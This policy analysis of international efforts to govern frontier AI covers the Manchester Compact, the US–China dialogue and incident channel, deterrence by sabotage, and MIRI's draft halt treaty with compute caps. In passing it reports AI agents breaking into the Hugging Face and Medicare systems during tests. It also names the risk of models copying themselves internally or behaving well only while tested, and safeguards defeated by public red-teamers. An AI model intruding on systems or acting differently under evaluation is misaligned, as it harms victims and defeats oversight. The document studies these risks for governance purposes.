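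Verification depends on access to the models, which Britain cannot guarantee. The institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers, most of them American. In a letter it published in September, the institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other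 countries, but they could not guarantee access to the models either.

The institute was due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Britain would then lead negotiations during 2027, and leaders would adopt the Compact in Manchester on 27–28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Straits Times reported that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait until then to act. As of 4 December, he still planned to outline his ideas at the upcoming Miami summit.

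The G20's membership is the best argument for this route, because it brings the United States and China together without requiring the consent of nearly 200 states. The G20 also has a record of agreeing on AI. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI governance as a race or rivalry. But agreement may have been easy because it required so little of governments. The AI principles that the G20 adopted in 2019 are explicitly non-binding.

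The United States may also choose to stay out. It did not attend the 2025 summit in Johannesburg and declined to join the declaration, partly because of concerns about the host country, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. It made AI a focus of its own presidency in 2026, so it may be willing to discuss the subject. But President Trump has rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and any compact he could sign would probably have to leave enforcement to each country.

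### The Ditchley principles

On 4 December King Charles III hosted AI executives at Buckingham Palace for the launch of another set of principles, which the Ditchley Foundation published, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026). They grew out of a September meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and some reports call them the Dumfries House Principles. One is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended, but the principles are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). They may help to keep companies talking, but they add very little as a check on extreme risk.

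### Do voluntary agreements become binding?

Supporters of these initiatives hope that each step will make the next one easier. First, governments would test the same models in the same way. Britain and Canada have not got that far, but they have agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. Next, governments would turn the tests into standards that each recognises, so that developers do not have to satisfy every country separately. Britain and Canada's agreement also covers "interoperable" security standards, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). Finally, governments would allow only models that have passed into their markets, or buy only those models for their own use. By then most large developers would already comply, so they would have less reason to oppose a law requiring them to and some reason to want it applied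 to their rivals.

The Seoul commitments show that voluntary commitments can become law. About twenty months after companies promised to publish safety frameworks, California's law made it compulsory for the largest developers. But a written framework is easy to produce, and most leading companies already had one. A binding limit on risk could force a company to give up its best model, and no comparable voluntary limit has become law. Progress is also unsteady, as governments pushed the whole subject aside in Paris nine months after Seoul.

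In a more recent example, the Australian government announced on 10 November, the day after the Paris Call, that it would legislate for all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. They would have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, and publish safety and security frameworks, and a new regulator could impose significant penalties (Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)). The plan closely resembles the third step, but the government has yet to publish a draft law, define which models the law would cover or set a starting date.

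The OpenAI agents' intrusion into the Medicare portal probably did more than any declaration to prompt Australia's law. The government announced the law on the same day that it released the recommendations of its review of the intrusion. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction has become too great to ignore. Burnham's precedent fits this view, since the G20 rewrote financial rules after banks had collapsed.

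If Chatham House is right, the danger is how large the crisis has to be. The incidents of 2026 led to declarations and one national plan, but no binding international rule. A much worse incident might lead to one, provided people could still stop the AI involved, but governments cannot count on an incident being both serious enough to prompt a rule and small enough to stop.

Both explanations can be true, as they were in nuclear safety. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents whose radiation might cross borders. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and five months later governments adopted a binding convention on early notification that drew on those guidelines. The accident made governments willing to act, and the earlier work allowed them to do so quickly. Common tests and an agreed definition of a serious AI incident could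 be useful in the same way, even if the Paris Call and the Manchester Compact themselves never become binding.

### Answers to the six questions

| | Paris Call | Manchester Compact, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks? | Cyber attacks, mass-casualty weapons and loss of control | Loss of control, including through AI that improves itself, and misuse |
| When do duties begin? | There are no legal duties, and France announced no timetable | Not before an agreement in November 2027, and then only if countries write it into law |
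| Who checks? | Independent experts, with the developer's cooperation | Independent experts, who would need access that Britain cannot guarantee |
| Who can stop development? | Only the developer, which promises to have a means of shutting a model down | Undecided; people must be able to "step in", but Britain has not specified who |
| Who is bound? | Nobody by law; six states and ten companies had signed by 10 November | Nobody yet; G20 members include the United States and China |
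| Does it keep pace? | Signatories promise test methods that keep up with new capabilities | Technical work can start at once, but leaders would not adopt the text for almost a year |

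## The United States–China dialogue on superintelligence

Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories of the Paris Call, and the Manchester Compact would achieve little without both. The two governments have had their own forum since September 2026, which the United States calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, though the talks concern AI in general.

### Why these two states matter most

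Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and most of those chips are in two countries. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had catalogued, and China about 15%. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from European ones. The shares have probably changed since then, but *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that President Trump still puts the United States first and China second, with no other country close. An agreement between the two countries could therefore cover almost every company able to train a frontier model.

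China lags further behind the United States in chips than in models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the relationship, said after a trip to China in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Epoch AI found in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by only seven months on average since 2023. If that gap still holds, a one-year halt that China did not join could end the American lead in models.

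### China's own rules on extreme risks

China regulates AI more tightly than the United States does, but its binding rules mostly concern the content that AI services provide to the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures expressly exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. They would therefore not cover a frontier model used only inside the company, and the EU's AI Act may not cover it either.

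China addresses extreme risks mainly in a document without legal force, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published it in 2024 and revised it a year later. Unlike the G7's code, the framework lists loss of control as a danger. It also has a special tier for advanced systems trained with roughly 10^26 operations, close to California's threshold, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute.

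The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI have written a more detailed procedure for developers, which binds only those that adopt it. As GCSP notes, it requires tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release. A "yellow line" is a warning to strengthen safeguards, and a "red line" marks a danger the developer must not accept.

Beijing may have more power over AI companies than its formal law provides. Chinese officials can pressure a company without first winning a court case, so they could probably stop a training run that alarmed them even without a statute on the subject. But this power does little to reassure Washington, which cannot see when officials use it or what would alarm them.

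### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American side called them "candid and constructive", according to SecurityWeek. The Chinese government used the occasion to argue that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

China treated the talks partly as a way to steady its wider relationship with the United States, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, while the White House and State Department focused on national security and managing AI's risks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the Geneva meeting stalled, and they advise both governments to send both senior officials and technical experts.

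Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first shared commitment that November in Lima, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. Neither can inspect the other's command system, but the commitment is fairly believable because no leader gains by letting a machine start a nuclear war.

Trump and Xi revived the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, their governments published almost identical passages on AI, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. Both provide for a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would happen "by" November, and Beijing wrote "in" November. The White House also announced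 that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI".

Bessent described a fuller programme in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The channel would also let either country alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). However, this was an American minister's expectation, and the September passages do not mention testing.

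Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on both countries to communicate and coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account attributes this to Xi alone and doesn't mention the incident channel, military AI or any limit on development. The United States had not published its own account by the next day, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

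| Commitment | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (2024) | Published account | Published account |
| Dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Published text | Published text |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's speech | Not in the September text |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's television interview | Not in the Shenzhen account |
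| "Moderate regulations" on AI | Trump's remarks to a reporter | Not in the Shenzhen account |

### The unwritten understanding on military AI

Bessent announced the military understanding on CNBC on 20 November. It did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

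The lack of a text matters because Bessent described the understanding in two different ways. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would bar a drone from picking its own target, while the second would allow it if a person had ordered the operation. Either version could also allow an officer to approve a hundred targets a minute without examining any of them.

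Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations if there are no clear limits on which decisions people must make. Both countries' militaries have reasons to want speed. Liao said China's military hopes to use AI to act faster than its opponents. In September, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

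A clear version of the understanding would lower the risk that an AI error starts or widens a war. It would not restrict the training of more capable models, including those that armies build.

### What the incident channel could do

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the September summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). That threshold could exclude the most useful early warnings, such as a model copying itself inside a company without yet harming anyone.

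The clearest use for a channel is to prevent misunderstandings. A Chinese scholar whose views appear in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Suppose American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers and might suspect American intelligence. A prompt call explaining the fault could prevent retaliation, and technical details could help the power company stop the agents.

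But the US government can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until a week after it ended, and no federal AI law required a report. The government would then have to admit the fault to its main rival, and doing so might reveal how capable the model was. China would also have to believe the explanation, even though a spy agency caught carrying out an attack could give the same one.

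Regular contact before a crisis would make such a message more credible. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum that draws on the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. Those talks show that rivals can sustain a narrow exchange for years, but China suspended them in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. If an AI channel were suspended during a similar dispute, the two governments would be unable to use it when a misunderstanding is most dangerous.

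Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel that would be used routinely and carry only technical information. It would cover loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by people outside government, and leave deliberate attacks by either state to other channels. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security centre in Beijing, would also start with misuse by people outside government, because neither government wants terrorists to get help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. These are sensible first steps, but a voluntary channel would not oblige either country to warn the other.

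### What neither side has accepted

Neither government agrees in any of these texts to limit the training, capabilities or internal use of its own models, or to let the other check anything. Each would be free to build a superintelligence, in the older sense of the word, as fast as it could.

The American government's main reason is that it considers losing the race worse than the risks of running it. In September, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). He also argues that leading American models are the best defence against Chinese ones, and told CNBC that every AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. That claim is wrong, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's. The argument for strong defences doesn't depend on the claim, but American models can be dangerous too.

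The administration also objects to international control in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump has been less consistent, saying after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". His position leaves room for rules on testing, but probably not a cap on the most profitable models.

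China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold others back. Xi wants AI under human control, but he has not publicly proposed slowing its development to keep it there. A Chinese negotiator could see capping AI at today's level as a way to make the American lead permanent.

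American export controls make that suspicion reasonable. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The United States is trying to slow China's AI development while accepting no limit on its own. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the new rule. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the AI talks altogether, which might save the dialogue but would postpone the main dispute about who may build what.

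Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) expected only modest steps. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but aggressive joint action is very difficult because each values AI for competing with the other.

### Why rivals race, in invented numbers

A simple game with invented numbers shows when two states would hold back and when they would race. Each state chooses either to race, developing AI as fast as it can, or to hold back. A state that races alone gains 10, and the one that falls behind gets 0. If both make the same choice, they progress equally and gain 5 each. Racing also brings some chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose 100, even if one of them held back.

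In the low-risk case, the chance of catastrophe is 2% with one racer and 3% with two. In the high-risk case, it is 10% with one and 12% with two. A state's expected result is its gain minus 100 times the chance of catastrophe.

| What the two states do | Result for your state, low risk | Result for your state, high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 |
| You race alone | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
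| You hold back and the rival races | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Both race | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 12 = −7 |

When the risk is low, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the state gets 8 by racing and 5 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and −2 by holding back. Both states therefore race and get 2, although both would have got 5 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Without penalties, a promise to hold back would not last, because each state would gain by breaking it.

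When the risk is high, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too (5) than by racing (0), so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, even though each state gets −7, because a state that stopped alone would get −10. Two governments that both fear a catastrophe could therefore still race towards it because each expects the other to.

Whether a country does better by holding back depends on q, the probability that its rival also holds back. Holding back is worth 5q − 10(1 − q) and racing is worth −7(1 − q), so holding back is better if q is above 37.5%. If falling behind lowered the payoff by a further 50, as someone who shares Bessent's fear of a Chinese victory might think, holding back alone would be worth −60, and q would have to exceed about 91%. An agreement is still possible when the two sides fear losing, but each needs much stronger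 proof that the other is complying.

Restraint also requires both governments to believe that the risk is high, because one sceptical government is enough to make both race. If Washington puts the risk from one country racing alone at 2% and Beijing puts it at 10%, Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing, expecting that, will prefer a payoff of −7 over −10 and race as well.

An exchange of test results could bring the two governments' estimates of the risk closer together. The dialogue offers much less assurance about what the other side is doing. That assurance would require the technical checks described in a later section. The game leaves out factors such as domestic politics, companies that ignore their governments, and the chance to punish a broken promise in later rounds. It also treats mutual restraint as perfectly safe, but restraint would still carry risk if both sides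 kept developing AI at a slower pace.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a way to restrain an AI race without relying on trust. The name comes from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

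A state that saw its rival close to superintelligence would fear that the rival might use the system to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it. It would therefore sabotage the project. It could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, and in the extreme case bomb the data centre or its power supply. Because each side knows the other would do this, neither tries to reach superintelligence alone. The paper presents this as largely a description of how great powers would already behave, and recommends making the threat of sabotage clearer and safer, for example by building data centres away from cities.

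In the low-risk game, racing alone is worth 8 and mutual restraint is worth 5. If successful sabotage left a racer with nothing, racing alone would become the worse choice once sabotage succeeded more than three times in eight. Deterrence by sabotage does not require the two governments to share a belief about extinction, since a government that cares only about being dominated would still have a reason to sabotage its rival. It also does not require inspectors or a signed agreement, neither of which the two governments have accepted.

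Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, objected soon after the paper appeared that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after a visible attack, whereas sabotage would have to come before the feared event, based on intelligence about a process that may look like ordinary AI research from outside. A state might start a war over a harmless model by striking too early, or act too late because it waited for certainty.

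Sabotage may also fail. A developer can spread its training over several sites, keep copies of its model weights and hide or fortify its data centres. A strike cannot destroy what researchers have learned, so it may delay them by only a few months. The threat of a strike also gives developers a reason to work in secret, which would make the work harder to supervise and a dangerous system easier to miss. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also cause the kind of catastrophe that deterrence is meant to prevent.

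The threat of sabotage would also undermine the incident channel. If each side was known to sabotage the other's models, a government whose system began to malfunction would have to consider whether its rival had caused the fault, and might not report it. Some fear of sabotage may restrain both countries whether or not they adopt sabotage as policy. But that fear gives neither country a reliable way to know that the other has stopped, which an agreement could at least try to provide.

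### Answers to the six questions

| | Dialogue and incident channel | Military understanding, as reported | China's domestic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks? | AI risks and incidents in general, with neither defined | Major military action without a human; the 2024 text covers nuclear weapons only | Mainly harmful content; a voluntary framework names loss of control |
| When do duties begin? | There are no legal duties | There are no legal duties | Before a service reaches the public; internal models are outside |
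| Who checks? | Nobody | Nobody | Regulators check public services; developers do most testing for extreme risks |
| Who can stop development? | Only each government on its own territory | Nobody; it concerns the use of AI | Officials can suspend a public service, and could probably stop a training run informally |
| Who is bound? | Neither government by law, and no company | Nobody; no published text exists | Companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China |
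| Does it keep pace? | Regular meetings could adjust it quickly, but a quarrel could end them | There is no agreed text to update | TC260 revised its framework after a year; binding rules still centre on public services |

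## Draft treaties to halt, cap or slow AI development

The Super Intelligence Dialogue does not limit either country's models, but several people outside government have drafted agreements that would. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development. It borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

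The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), members of its governance team, set out fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under these articles, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, for decades if necessary. The researchers call their numbers best guesses. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version that accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's book, admits that its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

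### What developers could still train

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so the draft limits training compute instead.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
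| More than 10^24 operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

These limits are far stricter than any existing law. The EU's strictest duties begin at ten times the ban's threshold for training computation, and California's at a hundred times. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the ban's threshold.

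People could keep using ChatGPT and other existing AI models, but companies such as OpenAI could no longer train much better ones. The rules would also cover models that a company never meant to sell, which would close the largest gap in the EU's AI Act.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using existing models, which has become a weakness. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to help much to create superintelligence. A year later, Anthropic's models were doing a substantial share of the company's research. If such models can discover better training methods, a treaty also has to control what people do with them. Scher and colleagues accept this and warn that it would require much more invasive checks. Their belief that the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025 is harder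 to defend now.

### Chips

Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, would have 120 days to move their chips to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect companies and universities but hardly any individuals. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely.

The number 16 follows from the limits on training. At a realistic speed, a private cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the lower limit, and two years to perform 10^24, where the ban begins.

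Chip factories could keep operating only under monitoring. The United States and China could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

### Why a compute cap loses its value

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would be 27 times as efficient after three years. A developer could then stay within the cap, using 10^24 operations, and still build a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 three years earlier, well above the EU's threshold.

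To keep the cap equally strict, officials would have to divide it by three every year. They would also have to reduce the largest permitted unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of an H100 after three years and 0.2 after four. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers. By the fourth year, officials would have to monitor people who own one or two ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

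Their threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which covers language models from 2012 to 2023. Its uncertainty range is about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

Later estimates differ far more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured gains appear only in large models. It estimated that the total gain for small models between 2012 and 2023 was less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. Aaron Scher, the MIRI draft's first author, estimated gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025 in a December 2025 post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

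| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | What a fixed cap permits after three years, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | At most 1.5-fold | About 3 times as much |
| Ho and colleagues, low end | 1.8-fold | About 6 times |
| Ho and colleagues, central figure | 3-fold | 27 times |
| Ho and colleagues, high end | 5.3-fold | About 150 times |
| Scher, recent models | 16-fold to 60-fold | About 4,000 to 216,000 times |

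These estimates measure different things. Scher's includes improvements made after a model's initial training, some of which probably come from training small models on the output of stronger ones. Under a halt, nobody would be building stronger models, so this source of improvement would run out. Gundlach's small models were far below the cap, so the gains for a model just under it may be larger. But a treaty should not contain a fixed cap if the cap's value could fall threefold or a hundred-thousandfold in three years. Officials would need to measure the actual rate and revise the cap at least yearly.

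To slow AI progress, the draft would also forbid research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips. Members would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the most dangerous of this research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

A partial ban would still help. If it cut the yearly gain from 3-fold to 1.3-fold, the cap would take almost 18 years, instead of about four, to lose 99% of its value. The danger is a sudden breakthrough like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Ho and colleagues estimate cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

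The research ban is the most troubling part of the draft for a free society. The draft cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear knowledge secret from the moment anyone discovers it. American courts have never settled whether that rule violates free speech. Bomb design was a narrow subject with few private uses, whereas companies and universities everywhere use machine learning. An engineer who finds a faster way to train a medical model may have found a faster way to train a chatbot too. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, but around 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and many of them would need to know which of their ideas were illegal.

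### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and update the technical limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change a threshold immediately, and the change could stand for up to 30 days without the Council's approval.

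Other countries could join, but they could only make recommendations, while the Council could amend the treaty for every member. If Brazil or Kenya joined, it would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres under rules that two other governments could change.

The consensus rule also weakens the agreement between the US and China. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs the Council's consent, so either country could block one on its own territory, and either could veto a finding that it had broken the agreement. Routine monitoring of declared sites would continue, and each country could still use its own intelligence agencies, but the Council would have the least power over the two countries most able to build superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council's members vote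 to stop it. Adopting that rule would require a Council with more than two members.

Critics fear that this system would help governments abuse power, since it puts AI chips in a few supervised places and tracks what researchers do. Scher and colleagues accept that danger but think the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but less reassuring for people who doubt it is coming, since they would be under surveillance anyway. The draft also permits lighter checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, so governments would keep capable AI under looser supervision than their citizens would face. Independent courts and a larger Council would reduce the danger, but the draft includes neither.

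### Countries that stay outside

A halt that binds only some developers gives the others an advantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country might catch up within a couple of years.

The draft would deal with non-members mainly by denying them chips. This would put strong pressure on them because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A country that joined could buy chips and run existing models under supervision, which is a good reason to join.

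How much an outsider could gain depends on how many chips it already had. By the draft's figures, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the banned level of 10^24 operations in under 12 days, but would need more than three years to reach 10^26, a level that present frontier models have passed. With 10,000 chips, reaching 10^26 would take about four months. To stop an outsider from taking the lead, export controls therefore have to keep it from collecting tens of thousands of chips, but they don't have to catch every smuggled one. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so a large stock would already exist if controls were introduced late.

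If sanctions failed, members could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They would have to treat force as a last resort, explain their reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. They could not use force to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

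This part of the draft could start a war. The paper argues that states already attack programmes they fear, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in June 2025, and that written rules would make such attacks rarer and more limited. The draft's rules are too loose to do that, because they treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company in a non-member state could give others grounds for an air strike by training a model smaller than DeepSeek-V3, even though its country never agreed to the rules. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack.

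A safer version of the treaty would impose sanctions for breaching the compute limit and require much stronger evidence of imminent danger before any use of force. Even then, a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state would be barely credible.

### What a halt would cost

Better AI might cure diseases and make poor countries richer, and a halt would delay any such benefits. The draft reduces this loss by not restricting current models or specialised research, but nobody knows how many of the benefits depend on more capable general models.

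As an invented example, suppose such models would prevent 10 million deaths a year, about a sixth of the total. During a five-year halt, 50 million people would die whom the models would have saved. With 8.2 billion people alive, the halt would save as many lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by 0.6 percentage points. A 30-year halt would lead to 300 million such deaths and would have to cut the chance by about 3.7 points to break even. This calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for a halt, and higher incomes, which would weaken it.

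Christiano, who puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if development goes as fast as it can, would accept either halt on these numbers if it removed even a tenth of that risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% would accept neither. But the case for a halt depends on how much it reduces the risk, and therefore on what has to happen before it ends. If developers restarted after five years with the same methods and no better safeguards, the halt would have delayed the danger at great cost and reduced it very little.

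### How a treaty's purpose decides its end

MIRI's draft agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting the limits, including years of success in making AI safe, expert consensus that the safety methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. These conditions appear in their explanation but not in the agreement's fifteen articles. Legally, the halt would end when the United States and China both agreed to end it.

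Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks at how treaty members would decide when to relax a compute cap, a neglected part of treaty design. He assumes that they would raise the cap in steps as they met agreed conditions. To choose those conditions, they have to agree on why they imposed the cap. A government that signed to protect jobs may want to resume development once it has a plan for the unemployed. One that signed to prevent extinction will want evidence that people can control the next models, regardless of any employment plan. If the treaty leaves its purpose vague, the two governments will probably discover their disagreement only when one of them wants to leave.

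The purpose also determines what evidence is good enough. If the aim is to prevent misuse, members could hire testers to try to defeat a model's safeguards. Finke describes an experiment in which no tester defeated them on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of combined work. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated them on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too early. Evidence about loss of control is even harder to get, because a model may behave well in a test and differently once it has more power.

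Finke compares several ways to end the limits, and each has a serious drawback:

- **A fixed date** is easy to check but unrelated to the risk. Companies could spend the waiting time preparing to race on the day the treaty expired.
- **A period without AI incidents** is weak evidence that stronger models would be safe, and someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an incident.
- **Progress in safety research**, judged by experts, follows the risk most closely, but governments may not accept the experts' verdict.
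- **A joint global AI project** could reduce racing, but any country whose participation was essential could keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

He recommends that the treaty last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A country could leave with four months' notice, so that it could respond if a non-member started to catch up. Four months is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre.

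If governments deadlocked, the limits would eventually end under Finke's plan but continue under MIRI's. A government eager to resume could reject every proposed condition and wait for Finke's treaty to expire. Under MIRI's plan, a government could keep the halt going forever, perhaps because it feared extinction or because its rival had more to gain from better AI. Someone who believes that resuming too early would kill everyone has to prefer MIRI's rule, but governments are much more likely to sign a treaty they can get out of.

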